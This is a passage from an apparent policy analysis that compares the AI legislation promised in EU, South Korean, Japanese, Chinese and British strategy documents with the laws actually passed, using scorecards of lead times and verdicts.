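Two months later the hint became a pledge when Ursula von der Leyen, the candidate for Commission president, promised to "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI within 100 days of taking office. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Commission later named this pledge as the origin of the AI Act. The pledge was part of her campaign for votes in Parliament. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thought her agenda had probably won over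 some members by taking up issues important to the Greens and Socialists. Parliament elected her with nine more votes than she needed.

Observers disagreed about how seriously to take the promise. The trade publication DataIQ compared the plan to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's strict privacy law, in *European Commission chief plots GDPR-style laws for AI*. EDRi could not see how the Commission would manage it in 100 days. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* that the confirmation hearings had revealed little about the initiative and seemed to bear out rumours that it would be "relatively hollow".

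Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019, so her hundredth day was 9 March 2020. On 19 February the Commission published a white paper instead of a bill. It proposed the bill on 21 April 2021, more than 13 months after the deadline, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. The pledge correctly predicted the kind of instrument but was badly wrong about the date. People were right to doubt the 100-day deadline, but concluding that the law had died when the deadline passed would have been a worse mistake than trusting the date.

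The white paper was less definite than the pledge about whether there would be a law. The Commission concluded only that "a new legislation specifically on AI may be needed". The paper was far more informative about what such a law might contain. By October 2020 Parliament was also pressing for a law, and its resolution on AI ethics included a draft regulation.

A pledge by a Commission president also deserves more weight than a similar sentence in most national strategies. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, the Commission has a monopoly on proposing EU laws, so the person who made this pledge controlled the first step. Most proposals then pass. By the Commission's own count, Parliament and the Council had adopted or agreed 348 of the 515 proposals made under the previous president, Jean-Claude Juncker, including 28 of the 30 on the digital single market. The main question for a forecaster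 in 2019 was therefore whether the Commission would propose an AI law at all. The pledge was strong evidence that it would, while the 2018 documents gave little indication.

Much of the law's form came from existing EU product law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the wording of the 2021 proposal comes from a 2008 EU decision on product safety. The proposal's main enforcement bodies, the market surveillance authorities, were also already part of EU product law. The Commission had praised the existing safety framework in its 2018 strategy. A reader who followed up that praise by studying the 2008 decision would have had a fair idea of how an EU law on AI might work, but would not have known whether one was coming.

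### What the EU documents got wrong about risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and leaves most systems alone. It also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which none of the documents up to the 2021 proposal had foreshadowed. The table compares the risk categories with what the Commission had written earlier.

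| Document | Full months before final approval | Prospect of an AI law | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, April 2018 | 72 | Review of existing law "if necessary" | None |
| Coordinated plan, December 2018 | 65 | Assessment of safety and liability rules | None |
| Von der Leyen's pledge, July 2019 | 58 | Legislation within 100 days | None |
| White paper, February 2020 | 51 | New law "may be needed" | High-risk or not; no bans |
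| Proposal, April 2021 | 37 | Full draft | Four levels, with four bans |

The Commission wrote in its 2018 strategy that individuals "should know whether they are communicating with a machine or another human", and the AI Act now requires this of chatbots. The sentence doesn't count as an announced measure, because the Commission attached no date or instrument to it. It stands out from a long paper mostly because we know what came later.

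In the white paper, the Commission suggested that an AI system should normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment-booking software would not count, because that use is not risky enough. Recruitment systems and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) would always be high-risk. All other systems would face no new duties, though companies could apply for a voluntary quality label.

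The lawmakers kept most of the duties in the Commission's white paper but replaced its test for which systems are high-risk. The white paper listed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar list for the final Act, with risk management and monitoring after sale added. According to the summary in INNOQ's *Article Browser*, an online guide to the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an EU safety assessment, or if its use appears in a list called Annex III.

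The change matters to companies trying to plan. A bank reading the white paper in 2020 might reasonably have expected no new duties for its credit-scoring software, because finance was not among the Commission's example sectors. But Annex III includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, and it also covers education, another sector missing from the examples. The white paper would have been a better guide for a public authority, because a footnote mentioned asylum, migration, border control, the courts and social security, all of which are in Annex III.

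In one respect, the final law is closer to the white paper than to the 2021 bill that came between them. Under the bill, every listed system was high-risk. Legislators then added an exemption for systems that a company itself assesses as posing no significant risk, which has roughly the same effect as the white paper's second condition. The most recent document is usually the best guide to a law, but legislators can bring back an older idea during negotiations.

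The white paper's biggest error as a predictor was on bans, since it proposed none. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, a leaked draft had contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. Members of the Commission's expert group on AI also said that industry pressure had led the group to drop the term "red lines". Fourteen months after the white paper, the bill contained four bans: two on manipulation, one on social scoring by public authorities, and one on police use of live remote biometric identification, with exceptions. The Act as passed in 2024 has eight, including bans on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping and on inferring people's emotions at work or school. The leaked draft therefore predicted the EU's restrictions on facial recognition better than the published white paper did.

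The bans may matter less than their number suggests. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the bans on manipulation might have little practical effect, because they applied only where the system was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Still, a company selling emotion-recognition software to employers could not have learned from any official EU strategy up to 2020 that its product might become illegal.

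The Act also changes what researchers can learn from the strategies of individual EU countries. When the Commission wrote the white paper, several countries were considering their own AI legislation, and the Commission wanted to prevent a patchwork of national rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the proposed regulation could override national laws on AI even where governments had good reasons for them. If a Dutch minister had promised strict national rules in a 2019 strategy, the promise might have failed because the EU legislated first, and it would be unfair to count that as a change of mind.

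### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The 2018 strategy was much more specific about liability than about a general AI law. The Commission had an expert group working on liability, and returned to the subject in the coordinated plan, the white paper and the report accompanying the white paper. It worried that victims might be unable to prove their case. Someone who loses money because of an AI system's decision normally has to show that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the loss, which is hard if nobody outside the company can see how the system reached its decision.

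In April 2021 the Commission announced new liability rules to go with the AI Act, and in September 2022 it proposed two directives. One would replace the Product Liability Directive with a version that covered software. The other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It would let a court order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would presume that the breach had caused the output, though the company could try to prove otherwise.

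The new product liability law passed in October 2024. The AI Liability Directive made little progress. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

There were early signs of resistance. In its reply to the white paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, saw "little to no gaps" in the safety and liability rules. On its own, this was a weak warning, since the same group called the voluntary label "premature" and industry lobbies object to many proposals that pass. The new product liability law probably hurt the withdrawn directive more, because it removed part of the reason for having a separate one. But product liability law is unlikely to help a job applicant whom a biased system has wrongly rejected, because the applicant has not suffered an injury or damage to property. The directive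 might have made it easier for that applicant to sue.

The EU's liability directive is evidence against treating detail as a sign of commitment. The Commission had studied liability since 2018, set dates for its work, announced a law and drafted it, but the directive did not pass. The general AI act did pass, although the Commission had said almost nothing about such a law in 2018.

### South Korea: a general statute after five years

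South Korea's government published its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in December 2019. Its legal proposals aimed mainly to remove obstacles. The government wanted companies to be free to do anything with AI that the law did not expressly forbid, and it planned to draw up a roadmap for this in 2020. The strategy also called for basic legislation for the AI era that would set out principles and measures against harmful side effects. This came closer to announcing a general statute than anything in the EU's 2018 documents.

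It is hard to decide when the government kept this promise, though. In May 2020 the National Assembly passed a complete rewrite of the country's informatisation law, which covers digital policy in general and includes provisions on intelligent technologies. On a generous reading, this fulfilled the promise within five months. On a stricter reading, the promise was for a law about AI, which the country did not get until December 2024.

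The roadmap of legal reforms appeared in December 2020, on schedule. It divided the work into 30 tasks in 11 areas, including data, the transparency of algorithms, liability and technical standards for high-risk AI. Most tasks were amendments to existing laws, guidelines or further studies, and the government leaned towards letting companies check their own algorithms. A reader in 2021 would have expected a long series of small changes. The roadmap was more detailed than the strategy and more useful to specialists in fields such as medical devices, but it was a poorer guide to the general statute.

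The statute came mainly from members of the Assembly, who introduced a series of AI bills from 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged several of them into a single text that included the principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them afterwards. Civil society groups objected to it. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed on 26 December 2024 without the "allow first" principle.

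Prabhakar and colleagues describe South Korea's approach as a combination of development policy and a comprehensive AI statute, and the Basic Act includes both development policy and regulation. It commits the government to a national AI plan and support for industry. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to label its output, and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), though the government has promised a grace period before imposing any. The Act does not ban any uses of AI outright.

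The idea of a basic law survived considerable political change. Moon Jae-in's government wrote the strategy, and Yoon Suk Yeol of the opposing party became president in 2022. The Assembly passed the Act twelve days after impeaching Yoon, and it came into force in January 2026 under Lee Jae-myung, a president from Moon's party. This fits the opening-stage view well. The idea of permissive regulation fared worse, although it was more prominent in the 2019 strategy and companies would have liked it more.

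South Korea is still weak evidence that the strategy caused the statute. By December 2024 the EU had passed the AI Act, and legislators in many countries were writing AI bills. ChatGPT was also released between the strategy and the statute. It made generative AI a public issue and probably explains the labelling duties better than anything in the 2019 strategy.

### Japan: a statute that creates no penalties

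Japan's government published an AI technology strategy in 2017 and a broader AI strategy in 2019, both mostly about research, skills and industrial use. It relied on principles and guidelines to govern AI. In 2021 an expert group under the economy ministry concluded that general binding requirements for AI systems were unnecessary for the time being. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, were voluntary.

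In February 2024 a team in Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted the outline of a law for developers of the most powerful models, with reporting duties and penalties. The government then asked its own experts to study the question. Their interim report, in February 2025, recommended legislation but advised relying on companies' voluntary efforts wherever possible. The cabinet sent a bill to parliament that month, and the upper house gave final approval on 28 May 2025.

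According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's AI Promotion Act works through guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. If an AI service seriously harms its users, the government can investigate, advise the company and publish its findings. A company that refuses to cooperate may get bad press and lose customers, but it will not be fined under the Act. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

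On balance, Japan's Act confirms the country's earlier preference for soft law. Someone reading Japan's documents in 2021 would have guessed that parliament would not pass a general AI law within five years, which was wrong, and that companies would not face fines under such a law, which was right. The prediction about fines matters more to nearly everyone with money at stake.

A scorer can judge Japan's 2025 Act only by what it now contains, but there is a reasonable case for treating it as a change in policy. A statute is harder to undo than guidelines, and later governments can add penalties to it. The Act also created an AI headquarters under the prime minister. If Japan adds fines in a few years, the Act will look like the point at which the policy changed.

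### The scorecard

The table includes the checkable legal measures that the three governments announced in the documents described above. Lead times are in full months from the first announcement to the legislature's final approval.

| Announcement | Outcome | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, April 2018: guidance on the Product Liability Directive | New directive covering software, October 2024 | 77 | Arrived in another form |
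| EU, July 2019: AI legislation | AI Act, May 2024; bill 13 months late | 58 | Arrived as announced |
| EU, February 2020: voluntary label for lower-risk AI | Voluntary codes of conduct under the AI Act | 51 | Arrived in another form |
| EU, April 2021: liability rules for AI | AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | None | Dropped |
| South Korea, December 2019: basic legislation for the AI era | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | 60 | Arrived as announced |
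| South Korea, December 2019: rules that allow AI unless a law forbids it | "Allow first" bill lapsed in 2024 | None | Dropped |
| South Korea, December 2020: standards for high-risk AI | Duties on high-impact AI in the AI Basic Act | 48 | Arrived in another form |
| Japan, February 2025: a light statute | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | 3 | Arrived as announced |

Six of the eight measures (75 per cent) arrived in some form, and three (38 per cent) did on the strict count. Neither figure should be compared directly with the 56 per cent of election pledges to change something that governments at least partly keep, because this section covers only jurisdictions that passed AI laws, which inflates their rates. Another scorer could also reach different verdicts on some measures. For example, accepting South Korea's rewritten informatisation law as the promised basic legislation would cut the lead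 time from 60 months to five.

The median lead time is about four and a half years. The only short one is for an expert report published when the Japanese bill was nearly ready. Neither Japan's general strategies nor the EU's 2018 strategy had announced a statute. South Korea's was the only one of the three governments to raise the idea of a general law in its original national AI strategy, but its next official document on the subject pointed towards smaller reforms.

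The measures that changed form between strategy and law became stricter. In the EU, guidance on product liability became a binding directive, and sandboxes went from encouraged to required. South Korea's technical standards became legal duties. Only the voluntary label stayed voluntary. If governments wrote strategies mainly to look responsible, we would expect the opposite, that they would promise statutes and deliver guidelines. A company that had planned around the mildest wording in these documents would have prepared too little for the EU and South Korea, and about the right amount for Japan.

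## China's dated targets and the AI law that has not come

South Korea passed a general AI law five years after its first strategy raised the idea, and the EU passed one even though its first strategy had not mentioned it. China's government went further than either on paper, setting dates in 2017 for building a legal system for AI, but as of December 2026 the country still has no general AI statute.

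### Legal targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Most of it concerns research, industry and skills, but each of its three stages includes a legal target. In DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017), the 2020 target is "initially establishing AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas". The 2025 target is the "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems", along with the ability to assess and control AI security. By 2030 the laws and regulations should be "more comprehensive". The targets for the size of the core AI industry at the same three stages are 150 billion yuan, 400 billion and 1 trillion.

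Most national strategies contain little about legislation, so a timetable for it is rare. China's timetable is loosely worded, though. One regulation on one subject would satisfy "some areas", and the State Council did not explain how many laws make an initial system or promise a general AI statute.

The plan's section on legal safeguards is more specific. The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security. It also wanted a way to trace what AI systems do and hold somebody accountable, with clear rights and duties for those involved. It told officials to "speed up the study and development" of safety laws for self-driving vehicles and service robots, because those products were closest to everyday use. A separate section on supervision called for oversight from the design of an algorithm to its use, and for tougher discipline over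 data abuse and invasions of privacy.

### Did China meet the 2025 target?

The 2020 target was easy to meet. In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published principles for governing AI, and that November three government agencies issued rules requiring labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe the regulatory response of those years as only preliminary. Their description is fair, but the State Council had promised only a beginning.

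Much more followed between 2022 and 2025.

| Measure | Date | Made by | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Agencies | Companies register algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Rules on deep synthesis (China's term for deepfakes and similar media) | In force January 2023 | Agencies | Labels on synthetic content; users must register under their real names |
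| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Agencies | Security assessments and safeguards against banned content |
| Rules on facial recognition | 2025 | Agencies | Registration for anyone storing the faces of more than 100,000 people |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Agencies | Visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | Passed October 2025 | Legislature | State support for AI research; stronger risk monitoring and supervision |

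China has several levels of law. The National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee, which handles most legislation between the annual sessions, pass statutes. The State Council issues administrative regulations. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank lower. The Chinese phrase that DigiChina translates as "laws and regulations" strictly means only statutes and administrative regulations, although officials often use it loosely. Five of the six measures in the table came from agencies, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, and rank below both.

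A rule's legal level affects the penalties a regulator can impose. Where no higher law covers the conduct, a ministry can generally set fines of no more than 100,000 yuan, roughly 14,000 dollars. For heavier penalties, agencies have to rely on statutes about other subjects, such as cybersecurity or personal data.

Whether China met the 2025 target depends on whether these departmental rules count. *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, published by the legal directory Chambers, argues that they do. It says the foundations have "largely taken shape", and counts among them the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021. The rules are also applied in practice. Singer and Sheehan report that 64 generative AI services registered with the internet regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and in 2025 the Shanghai office penalised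 companies under the generative AI rules.

If the target meant a general AI statute, China missed it. The Cybersecurity Law amendment put AI into a statute for the first time, but its AI provisions mostly set out what the state should encourage and monitor, and they give companies no new duties. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who supports the rule-by-rule approach, argued in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that the government should eventually move algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher level of law. He also wanted lawmakers to settle whether the developer, the provider or the user is responsible when AI causes harm, a question the State Council had asked for work on nine years earlier.

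The fairest verdict on the State Council's 2017 promise is "arrived in another form." The State Council promised an initial system, and by the end of 2025 China had binding rules for companies and regulators who enforced them. But the government had described laws and regulations, and it delivered mostly departmental rules. The stricter reading goes too far, because it depends on an expectation that arose after 2017.

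The 2017 plan was a poor guide to the order in which rules would come. It gave carmakers reason to expect that they would be among the first to face a new national law, but agencies first regulated recommendation feeds and deepfakes, which the plan's sections on law and supervision don't mention. The self-driving law has still not passed. The Standing Committee received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026 that would create a road safety system for autonomous cars, according to the People's Daily report *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (Zhang, 2026). This was more than nine years after the State Council told officials to speed up the work.

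### The AI law in the annual plans

Discussion of a single national AI law grew in the early 2020s, and in June 2023 the idea appeared on an official list. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) reports that the State Council "quietly announced" it would work towards a draft, a few months after ChatGPT drew worldwide attention. Scholars had already begun writing model laws and have continued to do so, but these are proposals that do not commit the government.

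The State Council's annual legislative plan has two main groups of bills, those it intends to send to the legislature that year and those it is preparing to send at some point. The AI law was only ever in the second group, and the wording then changed.

| Year | State Council's plan | Draft AI law on its lists? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI law, in preparation | Yes |
| 2024 | Draft AI law, in preparation | Yes |
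| 2025 | "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" | No |
| 2026 | Accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI | No |

The 2026 wording is stronger than that of 2025, since "comprehensive" legislation sounds much more like a general law, but it comes from the plan's preface. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 drafts to submit during the year and another 28 in preparation. These include bills on blood donation, pharmacists and cybercrime, but no AI law.

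The legislature gave AI no higher priority. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the same year, has 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. AI is in a third, preparatory tier, where it comes after 22 named laws in a closing list of subjects that also includes taxation, support for farming and online abuse. The bodies concerned are to research and draft promptly, and the committee will arrange a review depending on circumstances. The committee used almost the same words in 2025.

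News reports of the two plans, which both came out on 11 May 2026, gave AI different prominence. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), from a regulatory news service, put AI in its headline. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), from the state news agency, did not mention AI. Xinhua's summary was the better guide to what would pass that year, though MLex's was the better guide to what officials would talk about.

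A careful reader could have forecast the 2026 outcome from the verbs in Zhao (2026), *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*. Zhao told the full NPC in March that the committee would "formulate" a law on cross-border corruption but "strengthen legislative research" on AI. The corruption law was in the first-review tier of the May plan, and it passed on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. At the same meeting, lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, so they were not avoiding the subject of AI.

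*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis that the newsletter AI Safety in China published soon after the March session, reached the right conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It found no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent and expected AI provisions to be added to existing laws one by one, even though the new Five-Year Plan calls for better AI laws, stronger algorithm registration and management of risks over an AI system's whole life, and the premier's annual report mentioned AI governance for the first time.

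According to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, the justice minister said in March that the government would speed up research and legislation on AI, and a deputy minister repeated the point in May. In July, IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported in its headline that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, would speed up the "AI Law", but the remarks in the article deal with risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

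The NDRC was clearer on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, promising to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation to serve as the main framework for the country's AI rules. Wang also promised separate laws on shared needs, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. This division almost exactly matches the one in the State Council's May plan, so the statement confirmed the policy without adding a date or a draft. An AI law listed in the first-review tier of the 2027 plan would be much better evidence that the law is coming than another speech.

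### Does it matter that the draft left the list?

Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the best-known defence of the 2025 change in a Legal Daily commentary quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). She argued that officials often adjust legislative plans and that the new wording did not mean the law had become less urgent. She saw the change as part of a broader strategy to develop a top-level AI law alongside laws on data, algorithms and particular industries. She cited official documents from 2017, 2021 and 2024 that called for work on AI law.

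Her examples of normal adjustment fall into three pairs.

| Example | What happened in the plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp Tax Law; Company Law amendment | Listed in some years but not others | Passed in 2021 and 2023 |
| Family Education Promotion Law; Noise Pollution Prevention and Control Law | Listed under other titles | Both passed in 2021 |
| Regulations on minors in cyberspace and on consumer rights | Added and removed repeatedly | Issued in 2023 and 2024 |

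All six became law, so a measure can leave a plan and still pass. They don't show how often that happens, because Zhang Linghan chose them knowing they had passed. Finding out would require counting every item that left a plan, including those that failed. A property tax law, for example, was on the legislature's five-year plan in 2018 but not on the next one in 2023, and it has never passed. Being on a plan doesn't guarantee that a law will pass either. Officials have worked on a telecommunications law since the 1980s, and it is in the preparatory groups of both 2026 plans.

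Most of her examples are also easier cases than the AI law. The stamp tax statute replaced a State Council regulation from 1988, and the company and noise laws revised existing statutes. The consumer regulation filled in the details of a law already in force. In each of these cases the government had decided long before that the subject needed legislation. Only the family education law and the regulation on minors created something largely new.

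Agencies published drafts of the last pair of regulations in 2016 and took seven or eight years to finish them. An AI law that moved at the same pace from its first listing in 2023 would arrive in 2030 or 2031, about when the 2017 plan calls for a more comprehensive legal system. Two cases are far too few to predict a date, and no official draft of the AI law has appeared, but they show that a law can still come after a long gap.

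Zhang Linghan was right that China still intended to pass an AI law. A year after her article, the State Council put "comprehensive" AI legislation in its plan, which strongly suggests it had not given up on the idea. She was less accurate about how urgent the law was, since neither the State Council nor the legislature has moved the item up its list. A good forecast in 2025 would have been that the law would not be cancelled but would not pass soon either.

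Officials and scholars give several reasons for waiting. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation is a global problem and has to balance regulating the technology with supporting it. Zhi described China's method as legislating sector by sector first and writing a unified law when conditions are ripe, meaning when there is a good understanding of the technology, how industry uses it and how existing regulation is working. Courts and local governments can supply some of that experience. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Liaowang, presents local AI legislation as scouting the way for later national rules. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't help predict when a law will come, because Zhi names no test for whether the conditions have been met.

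If China does pass a general AI law, it seems more likely to support the industry and set out general duties, as South Korea's and Japan's laws do. The phrase "healthy development" hints at this, and Zhi wanted legislators to put support for innovation first. A group of NPC deputies proposed a law in 2025 that would sort AI uses into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups, much as the EU does, but Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" if the legislature adopted anything so close to the AI Act.

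### Loose periods and strict periods

Singer and Sheehan's explanation depends much less on planning documents. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods and argue that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong.

In the first period, until early 2020, the government encouraged investment and regulated little. In the second, from 2020 to late 2022, leaders believed that Chinese companies had largely caught up with American ones, the economy recovered to 8.4 per cent growth in 2021, and regulators cracked down on the technology industry. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis date from this period. The third began when ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies were behind. Growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, American export controls threatened the supply of chips, and regulators became more flexible.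 The fourth began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that restored the leaders' confidence while the economy remained weak.

The rules on generative AI are the strongest evidence for this account. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required all training data and output to be truthful and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars publicly suggested changes, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the version issued in July was considerably softer. The NDRC, whose main job is economic growth, was its second signatory. Someone forecasting the final rules from the April draft would have overestimated their strictness, and knowing that the government was worried about growth would have corrected the error.

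The account fits the AI law less neatly. Singer and Sheehan say that China delayed the law as part of the shift towards development after ChatGPT, which agrees with the draft's two years in the preparatory group. But the State Council first listed the draft in June 2023, when it was most anxious to help its companies catch up, and removed it in May 2025, after DeepSeek had restored its confidence. If confidence led to control, we would expect the opposite. The weak economy may explain the removal, but then the account could fit almost any decision in 2025, because confidence favoured control while the economy favoured development. Singer and Sheehan recognise this and write that the combination makes the government's next moves harder to anticipate.

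Since the paper appeared in July 2025, the Chinese government has mostly tightened its rules. It has amended the Cybersecurity Law and, in December 2025, published draft rules for AI systems that simulate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. These are narrow measures, like those agencies had been producing since 2022.

Elections can't explain why China has not passed the AI law it planned, because the same leader has been in power throughout and the Communist Party controls both the cabinet and the legislature. This makes it more likely that uncertainty about a fast-moving technology and fear of slowing an industry also delay AI laws elsewhere.

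### The scorecard

The table covers the dated targets, the two clearest requests in the plan's section on legal safeguards, and the AI law. Lead times are in full months from the announcement to publication of the rules or passage of the statute.

| Announcement | Outcome by December 2026 | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017: norms and regulations in some areas by 2020 | Principles and rules on synthetic audio and video, 2019 | 28 | Arrived as announced |
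| July 2017: initial system of AI laws and regulations by 2025 | Departmental rules from 2022; AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | 99 | Arrived in another form |
| July 2017: ability to assess and control AI security by 2025 | Algorithm registration and security assessments, published January 2022 | 53 | Arrived as announced |
| July 2017: faster safety laws for self-driving vehicles | Draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, August 2026 | None yet | Still pending |
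| July 2017: clear legal responsibilities for AI | Still a gap in 2026, according to Zhi | None yet | Still pending |
| July 2017: more comprehensive laws by 2030 | Not yet due | None yet | Still pending |
| June 2023: draft AI law | Off the lists since 2025; "comprehensive" legislation promised in 2026 | None yet | Still pending |

Three of the seven measures (43 per cent) arrived in some form, and two of those (29 per cent of the seven) arrived as announced. If only a general statute could meet the 2025 target, that target would be classed as "still pending", and the share that arrived in some form would fall to 29 per cent. If departmental rules counted in full, the share that arrived as announced would rise to 43 per cent.

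China's lack of dropped measures is less impressive than it looks, because a Chinese project can stay in preparation for decades without anyone cancelling it, as the telecommunications law has. A British or Canadian bill dies when a parliament ends, so the scorer can record the date. For China, it therefore helps to note how long a measure has been pending. The AI law has been pending for more than three years and the measure on self-driving vehicles for more than nine.

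The plan's coverage depends almost entirely on how specific an announcement has to be. If general targets count, the 2017 targets for a legal system cover all six measures adopted between 2022 and 2025. But the plan's requests for legislation did not identify recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots or AI labels as subjects for new rules. A technology company could have learned from the plan that binding rules would exist by 2025, which was valuable to know in 2017, but not which of its products they would cover.

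## Promised bills that were not passed: Britain, Canada and Australia

The British, Canadian and Australian governments each announced plans for a binding AI law between 2022 and 2024, and none has passed one. Canada's government put a full bill before Parliament and Australia's published a detailed proposal, while Britain's plan consisted of one sentence in a manifesto and another in a speech.

### Britain's plan to wait

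The UK's *National AI Strategy*, published under Boris Johnson in September 2021, left open whether to legislate. Since 2018 ministers had held that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, should deal with AI in their own sectors. The government gave reasons for continuing this approach, for example that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software and that a regulator can respond to a particular harm faster than a government can design a regime for every sector. It also admitted that two regulators might make contradictory demands of the same company. Ministers therefore planned to compare the sector approach with two alternatives, removing rules that held back innovation and adding principles or rules for all sectors, and to announce their choice in a white paper in early 2022.

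The UK government under Rishi Sunak published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, about a year late. It set out five principles for all sectors, including safety, fairness and a way to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them without any new legal powers. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," wrote Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary.

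The government expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to give regulators a duty to have regard to the principles, but said it would not do so if the system worked well without one. That condition makes the statement impossible to score as a prediction, because if the duty never comes, ministers can say it was unnecessary.

Until they left office, the Conservatives did what they had said they would. The King's Speech of November 2023 included no AI bill, and Research Professional News's *Government official admits there will be no AI bill* reported that an official had confirmed there were no plans for one. The speech did include a bill on self-driving vehicles, which Parliament passed about six months later, in May 2024, whereas China's government has been working on the same subject since 2017.

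The Conservatives' position on the most powerful models was already shifting. Their February 2024 response to the consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, discussed possible new duties for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. They accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but thought it was too early to legislate. So by the 2024 election, the two main parties disagreed mostly about timing.

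### Labour's promise

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, quotes the party's manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

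Labour won a large majority in July 2024, and thirteen days later the King read out its programme. The wording on AI was weaker than the manifesto's. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the titles of planned bills in square brackets. "[Employment Rights Bill]" appears just before the sentence on AI and "[English Devolution Bill]" in the next paragraph, but no bill title follows the AI sentence.

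Coulter's Reuters report, *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, noted that the government had listed more than 35 bills but had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws" on AI. Bird & Bird found nothing in the briefing notes about the content of the planned legislation. The absence of an AI bill from the list turned out to be the best available clue to what followed. Ministers introduced the devolution bill in July 2025 and the employment bill became law in December 2025, but ministers have never published an AI bill, even in draft.

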